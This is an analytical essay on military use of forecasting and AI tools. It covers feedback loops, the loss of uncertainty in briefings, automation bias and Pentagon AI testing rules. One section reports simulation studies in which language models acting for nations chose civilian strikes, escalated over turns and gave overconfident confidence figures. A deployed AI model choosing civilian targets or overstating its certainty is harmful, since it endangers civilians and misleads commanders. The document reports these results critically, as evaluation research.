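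### A hundred replaced parts and no failures

Success can also hide whether a model works, even when conditions are stable and no enemy is involved. Suppose a model flags 100 gearboxes, mechanics replace them all, and none of the new ones fails. The result would be the same whether 40 of the old gearboxes had been about to fail or only 5. With the costs used earlier for predictive maintenance, $10,000 for an early replacement and $100,000 for a failure in service, the two cases compare as follows:

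| | 40 would have failed | 5 would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded after replacement | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of replacing all 100 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the failures prevented | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Net result | $3 million saved | $0.5 million lost |
| Expected failures if 20 had stayed in place | 8 | 1 |

The workshop's log contains only the first two rows.

One remedy is to open the removed gearboxes. If 40 have deep cracks and the rest are clean, the model was probably finding real damage. But a cracked gear might have lasted another year, and inspectors who know that the model flagged a part may look harder for faults. To avoid this bias, the workshop can mix in unflagged gearboxes of the same age without telling inspectors which are which. It can also run some removed gearboxes to failure on a test stand, although a stand does not reproduce combat flying.

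A random holdout gives more direct evidence. The unit leaves a randomly chosen share of the flagged parts in place and counts the failures. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random to find out whether they affect outcomes, and derive an approximate number of cases for each of the two groups:

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

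Here a and b are the rates at which the event occurs in the two groups, and χ² is 3.841 for the usual 5% significance level. If no replaced part fails, the formula gives a minimum of about 8 parts per group when 40% of unreplaced parts would fail, and about 75 when 5% would. Trials of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, while trials twice as large would detect it more than 90% of the time. A unit with only 30 flagged parts could not run a trial that needs 75 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability".

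They also stress that such tests can be too costly or unethical. No unit could leave a gearbox in a helicopter if the model gave it a 40% chance of failing in flight, so units have to rely mostly on inspection for parts like that.

Retraining can do harm here. Suppose the original records show 100 gearboxes with high vibration, of which 40 failed. The unit then replaces the next 100 before they can fail, and a clerk records them as "no failure". The combined records show 40 failures in 200, or 20%. After four rounds of this, they show 40 in 500, or 8%, which is below the 10% threshold for replacement. Mechanics who follow the retrained model will stop replacing high-vibration gearboxes, and the failures will return. To prevent this, clerks have to record that mechanics removed the part before it failed and that no one knows whether it would have failed, which is harder without a standard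 supply code for such removals.

Some American school districts have the same problem with models that predict which pupils will fail to graduate. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that schools give those pupils extra help, and if the help works, the prediction looks wrong. The schools want the help to work, but when it does, the model is harder to train and evaluate.

### A patrol at the predicted ambush site

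Mechanics can inspect a gearbox after removing it, but an ambush that was called off leaves little to inspect. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of an ambush at a bridge tonight, the commander sends a patrol, and nothing happens. Perhaps nobody had planned an ambush, or perhaps the attackers saw the patrol and went home, moved to another road or hid until it left. The log entry is "no ambush" in every case, so it doesn't show whether the patrol prevented one. Sending the patrol can also make a poor forecast look good, because attackers who want to kill soldiers may strike at a bridge they would have ignored if it were empty.

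If the commander sends a patrol whenever the forecast chance of an ambush exceeds 50%, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a patrol always prevents the ambush, which otherwise always occurs. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a patrol and no ambush, while a forecast of 50% or lower leads to an ambush because no patrol is sent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyzes the equivalent problem for Covid-19 cases and social distancing. Its solution is to give a separate forecast for each action. In this example, the forecast would be a 100% chance of an ambush without a patrol and 0% with one, which is correct whatever the commander decides.

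But a commander can test only one half of such a pair each night. Testing both means leaving some predicted sites unguarded, which is hard to justify if patrols are available but easier when they are scarce. A unit with ten flagged sites and six patrols has to leave four sites unguarded anyway, and could choose them by lot.

Even then, the attackers may move from guarded sites to unguarded ones. Four attacks at the unguarded sites and none at the guarded ones would make the patrols look very effective, though the total might be the same as before. The unit would also need to randomly vary the number of patrols from week to week and compare total attacks across the district.

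### The theory of performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form for machine learning and called it performative prediction. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source and looks for the model with the lowest average error. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's weights, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people use that model, and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

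PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a single case. Changing the model's weights changes both its forecasts and the cases that will be used to score them.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data produced by its own use gives the same model. Suppose an army sends patrols in proportion to the forecast chance of an ambush, p, and the patrols reduce the true chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% then leads to ambushes 30% of the time. Retrained on those results, the model forecasts 30%, so the army sends fewer patrols and ambushes rise to 45%. The next rounds give 37.5% and about 41%, and the forecast eventually settles at 40%, the only forecast that matches the ambush rate it leads to.

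According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, economists showed in the 1950s that such a figure exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The commander who sends a patrol only when the forecast is above 50% creates a jump, which is why no single forecast worked at the bridge.

Retraining does not always find the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function meets certain conditions. If the army's patrols were more effective and the chance of an ambush were 0.8 − p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 20%. Retraining would then produce a forecast of 20%, which would raise the chance to 60%, and the forecast would keep alternating between the two. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proposes combining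 the data from several earlier rounds. In this example, averaging the first two results gives a forecast of 40%, which is stable.

A model can be stable without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict the model, even if a different model would have a lower error. They also point out that a model can achieve a low error either by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

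Suppose staff divide spare parts among squadrons according to a readiness forecast, and each squadron gets just enough to make its forecast come true. Squadrons with forecasts of 90% and 10% are then ready 90% and 10% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, but the second squadron is grounded 90% of the time because of its forecast. A 50% forecast would score 0.25, the worst possible for a calibrated forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a general version of this, in which a model passes very strict calibration tests while having the highest performative risk. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of quality when the people who receive the forecasts also control the outcome.

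*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) identifies a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. A workshop that replaces every flagged gearbox gets the most protection if the model is right, but learns the least about whether it is. Leaving a few flagged gearboxes in place at random reduces protection slightly but helps the workshop test the model.

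### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A feedback loop can form when people use a forecast to decide where to look, and what they find there becomes the data for the next forecast. The best-documented case is in civilian policing, where PredPol borrowed its model from the study of earthquake aftershocks, on the assumption that places with recent crime were likely to have more. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that the model suits earthquakes better because seismographs record them wherever they happen, while police discover crimes only where there are police.

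*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how the loop works. Each day one officer visits area A or area B, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents recorded in each so far. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and only those discoveries enter the records. If both areas start with the same number of recorded incidents, about 52% of new incidents will at first come from B. B then gets slightly more visits, which add more records and lead to further visits. In the long run the officer goes to B every day, although it has only slightly more crime. If the crime rates are equal, the final split of visits depends on chance and the starting records, so the model cannot establish that the areas are the same.

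The team then simulated two districts of Oakland, California. The estimated crime rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

An earlier Oakland simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that PredPol's algorithm would have led police to target Black people for drug crimes at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The company replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce those laws selectively. That is a fair objection to the drug figures, but it doesn't rule out the feedback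 loop. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, by HRDAG, the human-rights data group behind the study, points out that even representative records become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs the patrols.

The results of the Baltimore simulation are more mixed. Semsar and colleagues also found feedback in ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple maps of past crime. PredPol was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. When it used records of all crimes, its patrols drifted towards mostly white neighbourhoods. They also describe a randomized trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in arrests by race between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. However, the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The feedback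 loop is well established in mathematics and simulation, but its size in real cities is much less certain.

Military surveillance could produce the same loop. Suppose drones spend 90 hours over one valley and see nine enemy convoys, and 10 hours over another and see one. The rate is the same in both valleys, one convoy every ten hours, but a model trained on the counts alone would rate the first as nine times as busy and send even more drones there.

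Ensign and colleagues propose using this idea to correct the training data, by leaving out a larger share of the incidents police discover in areas they visit more often. In their simulations this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true crime rates, though with a lot of noise. For drones, analysts could divide sightings by hours flown. Neither correction works if the same activity is harder to spot in one place than in another, as it would be if one valley were forested. The corrections also can't supply data that nobody collected. The estimated rate for the second valley rests on a single convoy, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. To find out, the army would have to send some drones there at random and accept that they might have seen more elsewhere.

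## What happens to uncertainty between the model and the commander?

Commanders seldom see a model's raw output. An analyst writes it up, software turns it into a symbol on a map, and a briefer describes the map in a sentence or two. The message has to get shorter at each step, and the probability, the time horizon and the warnings about the data are easy to cut.

### How a 30% forecast becomes an order

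Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the enemy will attack a fuel depot within 72 hours. The forecast might reach the commander like this:

| Stage | What the next person receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% chance of attack within 72 hours, plausible range 15–45%, few training data from this district | Nothing yet |
| Analyst's report | "An attack on the depot in the next 72 hours is unlikely. Data are limited." | The number and the range |
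| Map display | An amber symbol on the depot | The 72 hours and the warning about the data |
| Briefing | "No serious threat to the depots" | The difference between amber and green |
| Order | "Send the depot's guards to help build the bridge" | Any sign that the order depends on a forecast |

An attack is indeed unlikely at 30%, but the order may still be wrong. Suppose the guards would stop an attack, and losing the depot would be five times as bad as finishing the bridge late. By the same reasoning as for truck inspections, the guards should stay whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1/5, or 20%. The commander needed the 30% figure to compare it with this threshold.

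Dropping the 72-hour horizon can also mislead the commander. If the risk is constant, a 30% chance of attack over 72 hours is about 56% over a week, so a commander who takes the amber symbol to cover the whole week will underestimate the danger. If the symbol is still there after two days without an attack, the chance of one in the remaining 24 hours is only about 11%.

Risk ratings given as words or colours are also hard to combine. If four depots each have a 30% chance of being attacked over three days and the risks are independent, the chance of an attack on at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A commander who sees an attack on each depot rated "unlikely" could easily expect no attacks at all.

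Software can remove the probability before anyone sees it. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. According to the company, it can notify users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. If a staff set an alert for risks above 25%, the depot's 30% risk would produce the same alert as a 90% risk elsewhere. If they set the threshold at 35%, the depot would produce no alert.

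Even a briefer who reports the model's probability has to choose how to word it. "A 30% chance of attack" and "a 70% chance of no attack" are the same forecast, but people may respond to them differently. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72% of participants preferred a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people to a gamble that would save the same number on average. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems may undermine judgment through framing effects of this kind.

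### Words for probability

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant a probability of about 65%, and was surprised when a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

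Intelligence services now use fixed vocabularies to prevent this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, sets the American one, and British analysts use the "probability yardstick":

| United States (ICD 203) | Probability | United Kingdom (yardstick) | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
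| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The depot's 30% is "unlikely" in both countries. But a 40% risk is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one, which matters in a shared headquarters. "Unlikely" is also the lowest of five levels on the US Army's risk-management scale, so an operations officer used to that scale may take an intelligence report of an "unlikely" attack to mean that it will almost certainly not happen.

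ICD 203 forbids analysts to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgment in the same sentence, because it treats the two as separate. For example, three attacks in 10 comparable weeks and 30 attacks in 100 both suggest a 30% chance of an attack in a given week, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7–65% with 10 weeks of data and 21–40% with 100. A commander with only 10 weeks of data might reasonably send out a reconnaissance patrol before moving any guards, whereas after 100 weeks, more information of the same kind would change little.

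A published vocabulary helps only if readers use it. In an online study, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 terms. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. A link to the full table or a pop-up explanation made no substantial difference, presumably because few people interrupt their reading to use one.

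Replacing numerical probabilities with words also loses information. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories like those that intelligence analysts use, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The loss depends on where in the category a forecast falls. If a reader treats "unlikely" as 32.5%, the middle of the American range, the expected Brier score worsens by about 0.013 when the true probability is 21%, but by almost nothing when it is 30%.

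In survey experiments by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017), national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more willing to gather further information. These results contradict the usual objection that numbers will make leaders reckless because they look more scientific than they are. But when the respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving commanders numbers than for asking untrained staff to estimate them.

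Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, advisers reportedly gave Barack Obama estimates ranging from about 30 or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama later said that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty rather than given him more useful information. His frustration is understandable, but a summary such as "he is probably there" would have hidden the disagreement. With the numbers, he could at least ask why people looking at much the same evidence were so far apart.

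### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because no alert has sounded. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automatic tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

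Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with the help of a decision aid, which was either a human analyst or an algorithm. Some descriptions made the aid sound more competent than others. Participants gave an answer, received the advice and could then change their answer.

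People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This should worry armies that plan to fix the problem with a one-day introduction to AI, since such a course might move soldiers from the first group into the second. But the experiment did not randomly assign participants' levels of knowledge, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

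Soldiers may behave differently from the public, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Both groups did the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

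One reason for caution is that the survey of the public was complete by June 2023, while the cadets took part in May 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary student life. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took a median of 12 minutes to complete the questionnaire. An officer facing incoming missiles at the end of a night shift may behave differently.

More accurate aids can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People may still make better decisions with the more accurate aid, despite this bias. Suppose one aid is right 90% of the time and its wary users catch half its mistakes, so they get 5% of cases wrong. Another is right 98% of the time and nobody checks it, so its users get 2% wrong. But if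 the enemy changes its equipment and both aids drop to 80%, the wary users get 10% wrong and the trusting users get 20% wrong until someone notices the drop.

### Ignoring a good forecast after one failure

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, has also killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. International guidelines nevertheless concentrate on automation bias. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to reduce that bias.

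People often distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had people choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Horowitz and Kahn likewise cite evidence that distrust rises after a failure even when a system is normally very reliable. The crew of the USS Mason may have had better grounds for distrust, since they ignored maintenance prompts partly because some of the algorithms were wrong.

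Probabilistic forecasts are especially vulnerable because they can seem to fail when they are right. Suppose the enemy attacks the depot after the 30% forecast. A commander was 80% sure that the model was sound, meaning that attacks follow 30% of its 30% forecasts, and thought there was a 20% chance that it was faulty and that attacks follow 60% of them. After the attack, the chance that the model is sound is:

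(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%

Some loss of trust is therefore justified, but switching the model off is not. If the briefer reported "no serious threat", the commander will blame the model for a claim that was not in its output.

### Ninety to ninety-five per cent agreement

The US Army expects a large war in Europe to produce more targets than people can examine. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands its long-range fires headquarters there, wants to be able to identify, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, or one every 58 seconds. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) quotes one of his officers, Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, as calling this "beyond the human scope". In the same article, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that for now nobody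 is talking about delegating the decisions themselves.

Pickler's unit is building its own AI system for this work. Asked how the unit trains its models, Pickler said that people still check several steps, and that he wants a system whose results on 100 target sets would show "90 to 95% concurrence" with those of a room of analysts (*Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*, the Army's transcript of the press briefing; Wright, 2026). At that rate, if the system handled 1,500 targets a day, its results would differ from the analysts' on 75 to 150 of them.

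A system's rate of agreement with analysts can differ from its accuracy. Suppose analysts classify 100 objects as targets or harmless and get 90 right, and the system agrees with them on 90. If all ten disagreements fall on objects the analysts got wrong, the system is right on all 100, but if they all fall on objects the analysts got right, it is right on only 80. As with accuracy, a system that calls everything harmless would also reach 90% agreement if the analysts marked only 10 of the objects as targets.

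People and machines that use the same data can also make the same mistakes. If the only satellite image shows a convincing wooden tank, both may mistake it for a real one. At the same briefing, Carpenter said he wanted more advanced decoys for the enemy to hit instead of real equipment, and a capable enemy will presumably want the same. Training can make shared errors more likely, since a system that learns from analysts' past labels also learns their mistakes.

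Analysts' deference to the system can raise the figure further. Suppose analysts working alone would agree with the system 70% of the time. If they see its answer first and defer to it in two-thirds of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 90% although the system hasn't improved. Pickler did not say whether his room of analysts would work without seeing the system's output, which would avoid this problem.

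Agreement with experienced analysts is still useful as an early check, because a system that agrees with them only half the time is not ready for use. The agreement rate would be more informative alongside the rate at which two separate groups of analysts agree with each other. If that were 80%, a system that reached 95% with one group might be copying that group's habits. To measure accuracy, the Army needs cases where it knows the truth. Exercises can provide these, because the staff who set out the vehicles and decoys know which are which.

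### Language models as planning advisers

A targeting system can at least attach a confidence score when it identifies a shape as a tank. A language model asked for a plan returns fluent text in which weak and well-supported assumptions can read exactly alike. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely, all five will hold only about a third of the time.

The US military is developing several planning aids of this kind. Thunderforge, a project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft plans and orders for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific and test them in automated wargames. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, which the Army tested in a large experiment in California in July 2026. The Army says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or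 hours to seconds, but gives no figures on the plans' quality. Its researchers still intend to study how such tools change the work of planning staffs.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three publicly available language models in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted for rival nations over many turns. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90, so the choice of which model to buy can affect the risk to civilians. The average score for simulated civilian casualties also rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a test of single decisions would have missed.

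A language model's advice can also change with the wording of the request. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth (2024) put five language models through a military crisis simulation and compared their free-form answers. For most of the models, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the model's built-in randomness did. Two staff officers who word the same question slightly differently may therefore brief different plans without knowing it.

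A staff could ask the model the same question 20 times in different words and show the commander all the answers. This would show how inconsistent the model's answers are, but not how likely the plan is to succeed. Even if 18 of the 20 answers recommend an attack, the attack may be a bad idea.

Some of the variation depends on the countries involved. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts in international relations. All the models showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Drinkall's test also varied the region, but if the 90 simulations were split evenly, each model had only ten per region, enough to establish only a large difference.

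When asked how sure they are, language models often give confidence figures that are too high. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that these figures mostly lay between 80% and 100%, well above the models' actual accuracy. Newer systems can do much better on some tasks, as their success in forecasting tournaments shows. Forecasters can score those systems on hundreds of questions whose outcomes are known, but planners have no such record for plans.

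These studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, and their simulated crises had no real casualties, no superior officers and no lawyers. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave, and points out that strategic decisions rarely have one right answer. The results are weak evidence about how often a staff using today's models would go wrong, but they are a good reason to test each new model before using it, with several wordings and over many turns.

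### Displays and procedures that keep the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to show the probability. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had participants decide whether to pay for salting roads using overnight temperature forecasts. Those who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a single temperature. The advantage persisted when the forecasts became less accurate. This suggests that stating the uncertainty can keep users from losing trust in a model after an apparent failure.

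Ranges may help too, though some commanders might take them as a sign of weakness. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range around a statistic reduced readers' trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning did. Drawings of ranges are riskier. Hurricane maps show the possible paths of a storm's centre as a widening cone, and some viewers think the storm itself is growing. A shaded zone around an enemy unit's predicted position could mislead a staff in the same way.

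A display can also prompt people to step in when the model is unsure. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system that warns submarine crews when it cannot clearly classify a ship. In its example, the uncertainty is over whether a fishing boat is civilian or military. A heat map shows that the boat's harpoon has raised the military score, so the crew can discount it. The sketch, from the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrates a design, not a result with real crews.

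In experiments, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing people a model's confidence in each case helped them judge when to trust it but did not by itself improve their decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was correct. A warning of low confidence also fails if the model is confidently wrong, as it may be when conditions have changed.

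Past hit rates would give the commander a firmer basis for judging a forecast. A display could show, beside the depot's 30%, that attacks followed 13 of the last 40 forecasts of about 30%. Horowitz and Kahn found that the described competence of a decision aid affected how people used it, so users seem to pay attention to such information, though they may still rely on the aid too much or too little. The record also needs to include which sites had extra guards, because the guards may have prevented some attacks.

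Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. A staff could let an officer move the depot's 30% forecast up or down by five points and record both numbers to see over time whether the adjustments helped.

Of the measures against automation bias, recording the human estimate before showing the machine's has the best direct evidence. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice, with explanations, to designs that made people think first, for example by requiring them to decide before seeing the advice. The designs that made people think first reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance on wrong advice. The method also produces the independent human answers needed for a valid measure of how often staff and the machine agree. It takes time, which a headquarters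 handling a target every 58 seconds may not have, so staff might have to use it on a random sample. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an army that chooses its displays by user preference could well reject the most effective ones.

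## Who tests these systems, and has testing kept pace?

Four parties should check a new American weapon before troops rely on it. The company that develops it runs the first tests. In developmental testing, the company then works with a programme office, which manages the purchase for one of the services, to find faults in the design. Each service's operational testers then try the weapon with trained users in realistic conditions. The last check comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

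The company wants to sell its product, and the programme manager has a budget and a deadline. Service testers are more independent, but Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on the programmes for money to invest in digital tools (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

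The written rules work fairly well for models that learn from past records but poorly for newer kinds of AI. The Director's office has also lost most of its civilian posts.

### Test cases the developer never sees

In December 2024, the Director's office issued the Department of Defense's rules for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The rules call for four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune its settings on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It has no cases in common with the others, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For a model that predicts truck breakdowns, the fourth set might hold records from a brigade whose logs the developer never received, including readings from a few broken temperature sensors.

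Testers must also test the model inside the complete system, with the people who will use it, and keep testing after troops have it. But the manual as issued does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, so a language model that drafts a battle plan or forecasts an invasion falls outside these rules. The department planned to add generative AI once the methods for testing it had matured. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the earlier, developmental stage, but GAO notes that such guidance is generally optional.

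### Subscriptions, updates and spreadsheets

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Pentagon's general rule on operational testing, covers software and services as well as weapons. It formally requires operational testing for a subscription to a failure-prediction service, just as it does for a missile. But the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors and reports only on systems on an oversight list. For the rest, the military service that buys a system also arranges its testing. The rule applies only to things the Pentagon acquires, so a model that a battalion's staff build in a spreadsheet may get no formal test.

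Agencies sometimes get AI they didn't choose to buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, describes maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot the buyer had never specified. Agencies often bought AI as a continuing service, in which the vendor runs the model and supplies its output. The buyer may then be able to require only the tests in the contract. Staff at FEMA, the disaster agency, used an existing contract to save time and found that they could not require the vendor to test its planning tool after the award.

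The Pentagon had a similar problem with Maven. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly, and that as a result they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They are now adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts. Maven's managers did take the useful precaution of trying out several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones.

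In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, after officials concluded that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. Other teams working on suicide prevention could have used the lessons, but nobody documented them. None of the four agencies GAO reviewed, including the Pentagon, required its buyers to document such lessons. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to change this.

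GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are. But officials at all five agencies it interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI, and officials at NIST, the government's standards institute, said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet.

### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense had begun calling itself four months earlier (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

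The memorandum orders the department to eliminate "blockers" and names "test and evaluation and certification" alongside data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. This could mean removing obstacles that delay testing, or removing tests that delay fielding. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning. Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers generally use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

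He argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. He believes America's advantages are computing power, inventive companies, capital markets and two decades of combat data that no other military has. Commercial models improve so quickly, he argues, that troops should not be using one that is months or years old. He expects small teams competing on transparent results to do better than central planners. He also wants to measure success in the field, where operators try a tool, developers hear from them within days, and updates arrive faster than the enemy can adapt.

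Much of this is reasonable. Field trials find faults that laboratories miss, and delay does harm whenever the new model is better. Suppose a brigade's old model misses ten truck breakdowns a month and a new one would miss six. During a three-month test, the brigade would miss 12 breakdowns that the new model would have caught. Suppose also that the new model might have a hidden flaw that would cause 200 extra breakdowns before anyone noticed. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, skipping the test would cause 20 extra breakdowns on average, so the test is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the average is only 4, and the brigade should deploy the model at once. Hegseth's judgment could therefore be right for one tool and wrong for another, depending on how likely a serious flaw is and how much harm it would do.

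The AI office must also track how fast the memorandum's main projects deploy and update their tools, and devise metrics for how much people use AI systems and for the systems' "mission impact". The department will largely use those two metrics to decide which tools get more money and which to drop. Usage is a poor guide to accuracy, since a tool that always predicts "no attack" could have thousands of daily users. Mission impact would be a much better measure if the office compared units that have a tool with similar units that don't, but the memorandum doesn't specify a method.

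The board cannot waive the Director's power to approve test plans for major programmes, because a statute grants that power. The rule that testers keep a secret set of data comes from a departmental manual, so the board may be able to waive it.

### Whether testing causes the delay

In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to need about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Managers often blame these long timelines on problems that testing uncovered. In its December 2025 report on test policy, GAO puts more of the blame on assumptions made before testing. Programmes regularly start out too optimistic about how a weapon will perform, and the tests reveal the error.

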